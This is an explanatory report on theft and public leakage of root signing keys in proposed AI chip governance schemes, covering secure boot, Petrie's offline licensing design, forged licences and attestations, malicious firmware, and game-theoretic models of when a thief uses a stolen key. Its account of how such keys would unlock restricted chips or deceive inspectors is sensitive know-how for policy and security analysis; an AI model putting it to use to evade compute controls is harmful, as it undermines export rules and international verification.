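# Silent theft and public leakage of an AI chip governance root key

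## What is the root key, and what can someone who copies it do?

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved them across borders. Some proposals would put part of the enforcement into the chip itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. It would also let the chip report its identity and what it is running to an outside party.

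An AI chip governance scheme needs a way for chips to distinguish genuine instructions from fake ones, usually a digital signature. Someone must then hold a secret number that produces the signatures the chip accepts. The root key is the secret number at the top of this arrangement, and its custodian is the company or public body meant to be its only user. The custodian can lose control of the key if a state intelligence service secretly copies it or if someone posts it online. The two cases differ in who benefits, how the loss is discovered, and what the custodian needs to do next.

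Chip vendors already have signing keys, but governance keys for AI chips are still largely a proposal, and no theft or leak of one is on the public record. The evidence about such thefts and leaks therefore comes from the documentation of existing chips, general facts of cryptography, game theory, and keys that other industries have lost.

### Signatures, fuses and counters

A signature scheme uses two mathematically related numbers, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The holder of *sk* can compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for any message *m*, and anyone with *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) to check whether the signature is valid. The scheme is designed so that nobody without *sk* can feasibly find a valid signature for a message the holder never signed. In practice, the signer first computes a hash of the message and signs that instead. The hash is a short fingerprint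 that changes if any bit of the message changes.

Verification checks whether someone signed with the private key, but not who that was, so a thief's signature passes just as the custodian's does. Because the key is only a number, a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the custodian goes on signing as before.

Secure boot uses signatures to control which firmware a chip runs. When the chip powers on, a small piece of code that its maker fixed in the silicon checks the signature attached to the firmware image and starts the image only if the check succeeds. An owner who could swap the public key used in this check could approve his own firmware, so the maker writes the key, or its hash, permanently into the chip at manufacture, typically by blowing microscopic fuses. This key is called the fused public key. According to Nvidia's product brief for its H100 NVL processor, quoted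 in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), a device called the CEC authenticates the contents of the firmware memory before the processor may boot from it.

The fuses hold only the public half of the root key. Someone who grinds down a chip and reads every fuse under a microscope learns a number that the vendor could safely publish. "Losing the root key" always means losing the private half, which never needs to be in the chip. The custodian keeps it, usually inside a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the key.

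The root key can sign firmware images directly, or it can sign a certificate that authorises a second key to sign them. The second arrangement lets the custodian keep the root key locked away and use only the second key to sign firmware. The firmware-signing key is the private key whose signature on an image makes a chip accept it. In the simplest designs, this is the root key.

Signatures do not expire, so without a further check a chip would accept a three-year-old firmware image with a known vulnerability as readily as the latest one. The anti-rollback counter prevents this. It is a value in the chip that can only increase, and firmware with a version number below it will not start. Petrie points out that any signed release the counter still permits remains usable, so attackers can exploit one flawed release indefinitely on chips whose counter nobody has raised past it. A thief who holds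 the firmware-signing key can bypass the counter by writing a high enough version number into his image before he signs it.

In attestation, each chip uses its own private key to sign a report of its identity and the firmware it is running. An outside verifier compares the firmware's fingerprint in that report with the reference measurement, the published fingerprint of the genuine image. The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on someone's laptop. In Petrie's account, the manufacturer keeps track of every device's public key. Nvidia instead uses a chain of certificates that leads up to an attestation root, the private key on which trust in all the others depends.

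Revocation, finally, means making chips or verifiers stop accepting a key. Nvidia's brief lists it among the H100's features, next to rollback protection.

### Three powers that a key can carry

A scheme can use a single key to approve firmware, license use and certify chip identities, or it can divide these powers among several keys with different custodians. What a thief can do depends on which keys they copy.

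Someone who copies the firmware-signing key can sign any code so that the chip accepts it as genuine firmware. On a smuggled chip, the new firmware could omit the licence check. On a chip in someone else's data centre, it could leak the owner's data or fail on a chosen day. Both examples are inferences from how secure boot works, since nobody has reported such an attack on a governed AI chip.

A thief who has the key must still write working firmware to sign with it. Accelerator designs are mostly proprietary, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that firmware changes for governance would probably need substantial help from the chip's designers. A thief gets no such help, unless he took the source code along with the key. He also needs access to a chip and a way to load his firmware onto it, either through the ordinary update tool or by writing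 to the memory chip on the board.

Those last two obstacles mostly disappear when the thief, or the thief's client, owns the chips. This is the usual case in export control, where whoever wants to remove the check already has the chip. The obstacles remain when the target is a rival's guarded data centre. A stolen firmware-signing key is therefore much more reliable for removing restrictions from one's own chips than for attacking other people's.

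The licence key is narrower and easier to use. A regulator (or a manufacturer acting for one) uses it to sign licences, and a chip keeps working while it has a valid one. A thief who copies the key can sign his own licences. He needs only the licence format and the chip's identity number, not modified firmware or reverse engineering. The key gives him no control over the rest of the chip's behaviour. The key alone also doesn't let him switch off other people's chips, because a chip stops when it lacks a licence and he can't keep the regulator from issuing one. The regulator can still license chips, but it can no longer effectively stop the chips of anyone the thief supplies by refusing them a licence.

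A thief who copies the attestation root key can forge attestations for chips that don't exist. He generates a new device key, signs a certificate for it with the root key, and has an ordinary computer send reports that look like those of a genuine AI chip with approved firmware. An operator who must show that a thousand chips are still in Malaysia could use this method to have a server there answer for chips that left months ago. The forgery works only if the verifier checks nothing beyond the certificates. A manufacturer with its own register of every device's public key would find no entry for the fake chips. The stolen key also doesn't let the thief change the firmware on real chips or learn their private device keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting the device key with an enclosure that wipes it when someone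 tampers, but this would not protect a root key copied from the custodian's premises.

### Petrie's offline licensing design

Petrie's 2024 proposal is detailed enough to show how these keys work together. It uses offline licensing, in which a chip halts when its license expires, without needing a network connection. That idea came from CNAS and from a RAND Corporation study published the same month. Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

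A licence in this design is a small signed file with three fields: the chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. His example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At an illustrative clock rate of 1.5 gigahertz, that lasts a little under eight days.

Write *D* for the chip's own identity number, *N* for the highest licence number it has used so far and *A* for its remaining allowance. After secure boot the chip looks in its memory for a licence (*d*, *n*, *c*) with signature *s*, and it accepts the licence only if all of the following hold:

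- *d* = *D*, so that a licence for one chip does not work on another
- *n* > *N*, so that nobody can use the same licence twice
- *c* is a reasonable number (a negative allowance, for instance, fails)
- *s* verifies under the regulator's public key

The chip then sets *N* to *n*, adds *c* to *A* and starts work. *A* falls as the clock ticks. When *A* reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error and does no computation. The chip loses any remaining *A* when it is switched off.

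The chip must store the rising licence number where its owner cannot rewrite it, or the owner could reset the number and use one licence forever. Petrie suggests using spare fuse bits, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one bit and lasted eight days, a hundred bits would last about two years, so he proposes licences with larger allowances. For chips with no suitable memory, he suggests that the chip produce a request containing random data and the regulator sign that particular request.

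Petrie states that a chip owner who has the regulator's private key can generate licences that appear authentic. The owner reads the chip's identity number, which the design leaves readable so that owners can apply for licences, then picks the next licence number and fills in the largest allowance the firmware accepts. One forged file might last the life of the chip. The random data in the variant does not help, because it only prevents replay of old answers and the owner can now sign new ones.

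The design also makes possible a small act of sabotage that Petrie does not discuss. Someone with the licence key and access to a rival's machine could load a licence with the highest number the format allows. The chip would then reject every later genuine licence because its number would be too low.

### Why the firmware-signing key outranks the licence key

The ranking follows from where the regulator's public key is stored. In Petrie's design, the key is in the firmware binary, and the manufacturer's signature on that binary protects it from alteration. The whole licence check, the meter and the rule about rising numbers are also in firmware.

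Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore undo all of it. They can delete the check or freeze the meter, and they may not need to understand much of the code. It could be enough to find the regulator's public key in an existing image, replace it with one of their own and sign the result, though if the manufacturer encrypts its images, they would have to get past that first. They could then issue themselves licences while the rest of the scheme runs as designed. So the lack of working modified firmware may be only a modest obstacle here, although it is a serious one for most other purposes.

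Holding the licence key does not let anyone sign firmware. If the licence key is compromised, the manufacturer can release new firmware containing a new public key for the regulator, but no licence can repair a compromise of the firmware-signing key.

This fits poorly with the division of labour that Petrie recommends. He would have a regulator make licensing decisions, because chip makers have a commercial interest in approving licences. But inside the chip, the company's key ranks above the regulator's, so the regulator's authority depends on the security of the company's vault and the trustworthiness of its staff. Petrie notes that an employee could insert a backdoor instead of stealing the key. He also suggests having several regulators sign each licence, which would strengthen the regulator's key but not the company's.

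This ranking of the keys applies to firmware-based designs and could change with different hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of separate security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, because a firmware mechanism may have a single weak point that a skilled physical attacker can find. If these blocks checked authorisations in hardware, against a public key that firmware could not change, forged firmware would no longer be enough to unlock a chip. The number of blocks would also make physical attacks harder, but a copied private authorisation key would still unlock the chip if every block accepted the same public key.

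### Silent theft and public leak

Silent theft and public leakage of a root key differ in who has the key, who knows it has been compromised, and who knows that others know.

| | Silent theft | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the key? | The custodian and one thief | Anyone who wants it |
| Who knows it is lost? | The thief | Everyone who pays attention, including the custodian |
| Who knows that others know? | Nobody, since nobody but the thief knows anything | Everyone can count on everyone else knowing |

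The third question matters when, for example, two governments rely on attestation to check each other's chips and both have privately learned of a theft. If neither knows that the other knows, each may go on presenting and accepting reports as though they proved something. Publishing the key on a public website would end that pretence, even though neither government would learn anything new about the key. The theft would then be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

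Real cases may fall between silent theft and public leakage. A thief may share the key with an ally or sell it to a smuggling ring. A custodian may discover the theft and keep quiet, so the thief doesn't know it has been discovered. A silent theft can become a public leak overnight if someone steals the key from the thief and posts it, but no one can make a leaked key secret again.

A rightful holder can also misuse a key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the concern that a chip designer might abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a subtler case in a scheme where several states approve updates. All the approvers agree on a stricter version, but a few secretly sign an extension for the old version and keep using it in some of their own data centres. Although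 nobody has stolen anything in these cases, outsiders face much the same problem as after a silent theft, because there is a valid signature they don't know about.

### How things stand in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, is the nearest thing to a legal mandate for a governance root key, but it does not require one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42-0 in March 2026. Press accounts of that version conflict. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, while Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House select committee on China, says it mandates location verification. The committee text favours the first reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the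 text and notes that location checks by network ping are one of about four options, and that the Commerce Department chooses among them.

The later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the bill that its Republican sponsor offered in June, is more explicit. It lists on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company that all chips are accounted for, ping-based location checks through secure software or firmware, and a catch-all for other methods. An "attestation" here is a company's declaration, not a signed report from a chip. The amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It therefore would not direct the Secretary to require operating licences like Petrie's.

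By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final package, with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Eastland describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which is consistent with the options in the June text. The final text, once released, will show whether the measure keeps the June amendment's language on kill switches.

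If the Act passes in something like this form, it would affect root keys mainly indirectly. A ping-based check that runs in firmware depends on the integrity of that firmware, and a signed answer from a chip depends on the security of the signing key. The Act would therefore increase reliance on keys that vendors already hold for other reasons, without creating a new one for a regulator. Nvidia has begun to move in this direction on its own. Eastland reports that the company will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits.

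The technical building blocks are also only partly ready. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features that governance would need, but that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise rates the robustness of current confidential computing, which shields code and data on the chip from outsiders, as unclear. Petrie thought in 2024 that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept for his licensing firmware in three months and deploy a version within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, including Petrie, 2025) still treated offline licensing as something governments might adopt in the future, with open research questions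 about how to attack it and how to build it.

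## Who gains if a state steals the key and keeps it secret?

Depending on which root key it has copied, an intelligence service can remove limits on its own country's chips, send inspectors false attestations, or put signed malicious firmware into a rival's chips. These uses harm different people and carry very different risks of exposing the theft. The analysis of each use is based on how the chips and the proposed rules work, and on some simple game theory.

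### Freeing the thief's own chips

Suppose a state has smuggled ten thousand AI chips past an export control that relies on operating licences. With either the licence key or the firmware-signing key, it can keep the chips running inside its own facilities without revealing the result to outsiders.

A stolen key could also lift other limits. O'Gara and colleagues describe an "adjustable cap", under which each AI chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and exchanges data with only a set number of them. The cap would stop buyers from assembling chips into large training clusters without permission. Raising it would require authorisation from a trusted body such as a regulator, which a thief with that body's signing key could forge. The thief might not need to alter every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could connect supposedly separate clusters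 by passing averaged gradients (the updates that chips share when they train one model together) between them.

The thieving state's AI developers gain computing power that the rules would have denied them. Governments that rely on those rules and companies that follow them lose out.

How much the thief gains depends on whether the limit still holds for everyone else. Imagine two states that have agreed to cap their AI training. Each would most like to break the cap alone, which is worth 4 to it. It values the outcome at 3 if both keep the cap, 2 if both abandon it, and 1 if it is the only one still keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither does. A silent theft gives the thief 4 and the other state 1. If the key becomes public and the agreement collapses, both get 2. On these numbers the thief would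 rather never have stolen the key than see it published. (A state that wanted to wreck the agreement would rank the outcomes differently.)

Under export controls, the thief never agreed to anything, but keeping the theft secret still helps it get chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let American companies keep selling to third countries, where the US government might otherwise extend its controls to stop smuggling. If the US government learned that someone could forge the reports, it would have a reason to close those markets, and the thief would lose a source of chips. The thief may also get smuggled chips cheaply while the secret lasts, because a chip that stops working when its licence expires is worth little to a buyer who can't sign a new licence.

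A state would gain little today from stealing the key and keeping it secret, because licence checks on AI chips are still a proposal. The key would become more valuable as more chips depended on it and more governments trusted it.

### Giving inspectors false attestations

A state that has promised to limit its AI training could use a stolen attestation root to hide a violation. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a form of monitoring called "compute accounting", in which a chip measures its own activity, for instance in clock cycles, and signs the result. An inspector could add up these figures and compare the total with a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations above which a now-revoked US executive order required developers to report a training run. With the attestation root, the state could supply signed figures from a nonexistent hall of lightly used chips while using its real chips for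 a much larger training run.

The other parties may then be worse off than if they had no attestations at all. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a government or company that suspects its rivals of cheating may race ahead so as not to fall behind, and that verifiable assurance reduces this pressure. If the attestations are false, the other parties relax when they shouldn't.

Suppose, for example, that a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly breaking an agreement. The state would lose 100 units if a violation caught it unprepared, but it can avoid the whole loss by spending 10 on precautions, such as intelligence gathering and a reserve research programme. Without attestations, it spends the 10 because its expected loss would otherwise be 20. Attestations that it trusts might lower its estimate of the risk to 1%. It then drops the precautions, because 10 is more than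 the expected loss of 1. If the rival has the attestation root and is cheating, the state loses 100 instead of 10.

On the same figures, the state should resume its precautions once it sees more than a 10% chance that the reports hide a violation. It can't judge that chance by checking signatures, because the forged reports carry valid ones.

The harm is smaller if the deceived state would have taken no precautions anyway, or if it has other ways to check. O'Gara and colleagues think governments are likely to want several layers of defence even with controls on the chips. False assurance arguably also does third countries some good, because a deceived state that keeps to the limits is not racing, and one country cutting corners on safety may be less dangerous than two. But a fair comparison would also include the harm from the forged reports, which stop outsiders from examining the country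 that is cutting corners.

Honest chip owners also lose if the theft is later discovered. Unless the manufacturer has kept a register of genuine device keys, nobody can easily tell the owners' past reports from forged ones.

### Planting firmware in a rival's chips

A thief who has the firmware-signing key can also attack other people's chips. Malicious firmware in a rival's data centre could copy out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or introduce small errors into a training run.

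Stuxnet is a precedent for sabotage designed to look like ordinary trouble. It was a computer worm that infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) recounts that the worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, and hid the change from the control panel. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, but Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by only about six months.

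An attacker with a stolen key would still have to get into a guarded data centre and do the engineering that any attack there requires. The attack would also leave evidence, because every infected chip runs an image with a valid signature that the custodian never made. A competent examination of a single chip could expose the theft. The victim loses data or working time, and the chip's vendor loses some of its customers' trust. The thief benefits only until someone discovers the theft, and may then lose the key's other uses as well.

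### When is the key worth using?

A thief therefore has to weigh what it gains from using the key today against the chance of losing it. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this kind of choice by adapting Axelrod's 1979 work on the timing of surprise. Their model covers any secret means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computer system, and it applies to a stolen key with little change.

Each year the thief sees how much is at stake. It doesn't know what future years will bring, only how likely each level of stakes is. It picks a threshold and uses the key in any year when the stakes reach it. The value *V* of holding the key is then

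*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

where

- *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year
- *G* is the average gain when they do
- *w* is the discount factor, so that with *w* = 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now
- *S*, or stealth, is the chance that the key still works next year if the thief uses it now
- *P*, or persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the thief leaves it alone.

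In a year of use the thief collects *G* and keeps the key's future value with probability *S*. In a quiet year it collects nothing and keeps the future value with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die sets the stakes each year, so every value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. A thief who waits for a 4 or higher has *p* = 1/2 and *G* = 5. The table below uses their die and discount factor of 0.9, with invented values of *S* and *P* for a stolen key. The thief runs hardly any extra risk by using the key on its own chips, so both values are 0.95. An attack on a rival has a stealth of only 0.3. Once the key is public, the custodian is working to revoke it whatever the thief does, so both values fall to 0.1.

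| Use the key when stakes are at least | Own chips (*S* = 0.95, *P* = 0.95) | Rival's chips (*S* = 0.3, *P* = 0.95) | Rival's chips after publication (*S* = 0.1, *P* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **24.14** | 4.79 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 22.99 | 5.27 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 20.69 | 5.61 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 17.24 | **5.71** | 2.75 |
| 5 | 12.64 | 5.39 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 6.90 | 4.12 | 1.10 |

The thief does best by using the key constantly on its own chips. Against a rival, it should wait for stakes of 4 or more before using the key. Once the key is public, the thief should use it against the rival immediately, while it still works.

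The reason is easier to see if one compares the two choices in a single year. With stakes of *s*, using the key brings *s* + *wSV* and waiting brings *wPV*, so use pays when

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the future value that the thief puts at risk by acting. It is zero on the thief's own chips because *S* and *P* are equal, so any gain is worth taking. Against a rival it is 0.9 × 0.65 × 5.71, or about 3.3, so acting is worthwhile for stakes of 4 but not 3. After publication it is zero again because the thief will probably lose the key whether or not it acts.

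The die probably understates how long a state would wait to attack. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, and suggest replacing the six faces with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same chances of exposure, a thief should then wait to attack a rival's chips until the stakes reach at least 16, which happens on average in one year out of three.

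The table also assumes that the thief has a separate key for each use. If one key serves both, and discovery of an attack on a rival would also end its use on the thief's own chips, then the key is worth at least 24 and an attack puts 0.9 × 0.65 × 24.14, or about 14, at risk. No roll of an ordinary die justifies that risk, and with the doubling stakes only a 32 does. If this extension of the model is right, a state that already relies on the key at home will be reluctant to use it abroad except in something like a war. But the loss at home may be smaller than this calculation assumes, because the owner of a smuggled chip can refuse any update that would restore the controls.

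### How well does the model fit a stolen key?

Persistence is probably higher for a key than for a software flaw, because two people can find the same flaw independently, but nobody will rediscover a well-made private key by chance. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 3–5% of several hundred Chrome and Firefox vulnerabilities were independently rediscovered within three years, which implies a yearly persistence of 0.98 to 0.99, counting rediscovery alone. The thief can still lose the key if the custodian rotates it or notices the break-in, or if a second thief is careless with his own copy. Rotation may not help with chips already sold, because their fused public key cannot change. So 0.95 seems reasonable for existing chips, though the browser figures aren't enough to confirm it, and next year's chips may trust a different key.

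For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that use a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. If discovery were equally likely on any day, such an attack would have about a 31% chance of lasting a year, close to the 0.3 in the example. The average includes only attacks that someone eventually found, so the real chance may be higher. But the average comes from attacks on ordinary computers, and a data centre that regularly checks its chips' firmware could discover an attack much sooner.

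The stakes are harder to define. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the term is too vague to use, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political environment. They also object that the model draws each year's stakes independently, although crises usually grow out of earlier ones. They add that the model omits the harm an attacker suffers after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

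Paulson and Griffin propose a model with an explicit loss that continues after discovery. They show that when yearly gains and losses are constant, the attacker should act immediately or never. The earlier model omits this loss, which makes a large difference for a stolen key. By their formula, with the stealth values and discount factor from the table, using the key on the thief's own chips is worthwhile even if the yearly loss after discovery is twice the yearly gain. Attacking a rival is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about a sixth of the gain. The earlier model may therefore make attacks look more attractive than they are, but in both models the safer use is on the thief's own chips.

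The historical cases in Axelrod and Iliev support the model less than they first appear to. For Stuxnet, Axelrod and Iliev infer that the attackers saw the stakes as very high and expected the worm to go stale quickly, and then find that the model predicts early use. They explain routine Chinese espionage at moderate stakes by low persistence or, against some targets, high stealth. They conclude that China made a mistake when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, apparently too early by the model's standard. If the inputs can be chosen this freely afterwards, the model could fit almost any behaviour.

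The rare-earth case is still a useful warning for a state that steals the key. Japan released the detained Chinese trawler captain within three days, but it and other importers then invested in production outside China, so the same pressure would not work as well again. A state that uses a stolen root key in a minor dispute could likewise prompt its rival to replace the key and redesign its controls.

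The model is more useful for comparing uses of the key than for predicting a date. The advice to use the key constantly on one's own chips doesn't depend on the invented numbers, provided that such use adds no risk. The advice to wait for a 4 could easily change with those numbers, because waiting for a 3 is worth only 2% less. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher ones. A custodian who has seen no forged firmware in a rival's data centre, or in his own, has therefore learned little about whether someone has copied the key.

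### Nvidia, China and the argument about backdoors

Governments and chip makers have already argued over whether built-in controls would mainly help the wrong people. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay under US export limits. The regulator said in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025) that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contain mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It asked the company to explain the "backdoor security risks". An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

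The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a fuller answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Thubron reported on in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*. Reber repeats the denial and argues against adding such features. He writes that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create single points of failure, while good security uses several safeguards. His example is the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government design for encrypted communication with a key escrow system that would let the authorities decrypt users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and Reber says that keeping access in one central place also gave adversaries something to exploit.

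Reber is right that a thief gets whatever powers the key carries, and that a chip without a licence check has no licence key to steal. His argument is less convincing as a case against every kind of chip control. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed people's messages, while a licence key only grants permission to compute. Reber also has in mind a switch that disables a chip remotely, but the off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 uses no "off" signal, because a shielded, offline chip might never receive one. A thief with a copied licence key therefore could not stop anyone else's chips.

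An attacker could stop the chips by destroying every copy of the key, since no one could then renew their licences. Petrie lists this danger and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Those backups protect against destruction but give a spy more places to copy the key from.

Reber's objection to single points of failure also applies to the signing keys that his company, Nvidia, already uses. Nvidia's processors check signatures on their firmware, so whoever stole the signing key could write firmware that disables a chip, even if Nvidia had never built a kill switch. A governance scheme would make such a key more tempting to steal, because smugglers and restricted governments would have a new use for it.

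Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the licence key, a form of threshold signing. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch. These measures would make silent theft harder or less rewarding, but neither would protect the vendor's firmware-signing key.

A quorum would also address only part of China's complaint. Beijing said it worried that Nvidia's chips could be tracked or shut down, and the key's rightful custodian might do either without any theft. Splitting the key among several American organisations would not reassure a Chinese buyer. Giving a Chinese body a share required for every use of the key might, but it would also let Beijing veto decisions about the chips. Suspicion of Nvidia has since come from Washington too. According to Kahan (2026), in Ynet's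 Hebrew-language *What Is Nvidia Not Telling?*, a US congressman said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted to him that the company can track the location of its AI chips, contrary to its public position.

### Can only a state steal a key silently?

Intelligence services have the most obvious means and motive, and the hacking group Storm-0558 has already used a Microsoft signing key for espionage. There is much less public evidence about Nvidia. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm* (2026) reports that US intelligence officials suspected China's Ministry of State Security of recruiting a businesswoman to gather information about the company. Beijing calls the allegations unfounded, and neither that article nor The Korea Times links them to signing keys.

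A private group could also have reason to keep a stolen key secret. The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret non-state project with perhaps a billion dollars and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips at scale. Such a project would value a copy of the key that no one else knew about for much the same reasons as a state, and so would a company that rents out smuggled chips.

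Unlike a state that keeps a stolen key secret, ordinary extortionists make money by threatening to publish what they steal. In November 2026, a group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its leak site, and Nvidia said it was investigating a possible third-party data breach (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*). Another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have taken 650 gigabytes of Nvidia material and gave the company 21 days to respond, according to the Bulgarian article *Хакери удариха Nvidia?* ("Hackers hit Nvidia?"). Nvidia had not confirmed that claim. The group's list includes firmware and debugging material for server components but no signing keys. If the claim is true, the material could still help someone who got a key elsewhere write working firmware.

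Axelrod and Iliev's model gives one reason for the difference. Criminals who exploit stolen credit cards face roughly the same stakes every day, so they do best to use the cards right away and keep using them for as long as they can. States have more reason to wait, because a few events matter to them far more than the rest.

AI may make more actors able to steal a key. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This general rating does not show that the model could extract a key from a tamper-resistant signing device. An attacker might find it easier to break into the computers around the device and have the device sign a forged image. The attacker would then have one valid signature but no copy of the key,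 and would lose access once the custodian shut them out.

If more groups become able to steal keys, each thief's copy becomes less likely to stay usable. Axelrod and Iliev argue the same about the market in zero-days. When more people search for flaws, the target's defenders are more likely to learn of any one flaw before its owner has used it, so persistence falls and owners should act sooner. With a root key, the danger would come from another thief who uses his copy carelessly or posts it online. In their published figures, a resource with a stealth of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.6 is best used at stakes of 2 or more. The thief in the example above, with a persistence of 0.95, waited for stakes of 4. A state that expected others to steal the key would thus have less reason to save its copy for a war and more reason to use it in an ordinary dispute.

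## Who gains if the key is posted online?

Posting a root key online gives it to smugglers, criminals and governments that could not have stolen it themselves. How much they gain depends on which key it is and how soon someone writes software that uses it. The list of winners and losers below is inferred from how the chips work. Three leaks of other secrets give some idea of speed and motive: Nvidia's Windows certificates in 2022, the reported boot keys of the PlayStation 5 around the start of 2026, and the hacking tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016 and 2017.

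### From publication to working firmware

To unlock chips with a leaked firmware-signing key, someone must still write firmware without the licence check, test it on expensive hardware and get it to the people who want it. After that, each further copy of the firmware costs almost nothing.

Suppose developing an unlock costs $20 million and an unlocked chip is worth $8,000 more than a locked one. The work then pays for anyone with more than 2,500 chips. A state with 10,000 smuggled chips would gain $80 million and could do it alone, but a smuggler with 500 chips would gain only $4 million. If the key is public, one developer could do the work for ten such smugglers. Charging $5,000 a chip, the developer would collect $25 million for their 5,000 chips, more than the $20 million cost.

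The developer may not earn that much, because his customers can pass the firmware on. The first customer to post it online would ruin his business, and a developer who expects this may never start. So the first working release could be late for commercial as well as technical reasons. Someone would probably still produce one, because a government that wants to remove the controls on its own chips doesn't need to sell anything, and neither does a hobbyist who wants the credit. Hobbyists have done a lot of this work on games consoles, which cost a few hundred dollars, but fewer of them could afford a data-centre AI chip that costs tens of thousands.

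Users of the new firmware would also have to trust whoever made it. Once anyone can sign an image, a valid signature is no longer evidence of where the image came from, so a smuggler who downloads an unlocked version can't tell from the signature whether it also contains spyware.

A leaked licence key might be usable within days, whereas modified firmware might take months or more. Using the key would require only a short program that fills in and signs licences, and one person could write it for everyone.

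### Winners and losers

Holders of smuggled chips gain the most. When a state steals the key silently, only that state and its clients can unlock their chips. After a leak, other holders can unlock theirs too, as soon as firmware or forged licences circulate. Smuggled chips also become easier to sell, because buyers know they can unlock them.

Lawful owners as a group probably lose. A cloud company could load the same firmware to exceed a cap on cluster size, but it also wants to buy the next generation of chips. Petrie suggests making his firmware update a condition of favourable treatment under the export rules for future purchases, and possibly of the warranty. A company that depends on either has a strong reason to stay within the limits. Its own chips also become easier to attack, because a disgruntled technician who could already load firmware can now sign it too.

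Sanctioned states without strong intelligence services get a key they had little hope of stealing, and they can wait for someone else to write the firmware. The leak narrows the gap between them and states with better spies. They still need chips, which may become more expensive once other buyers also know that smuggled chips will work.

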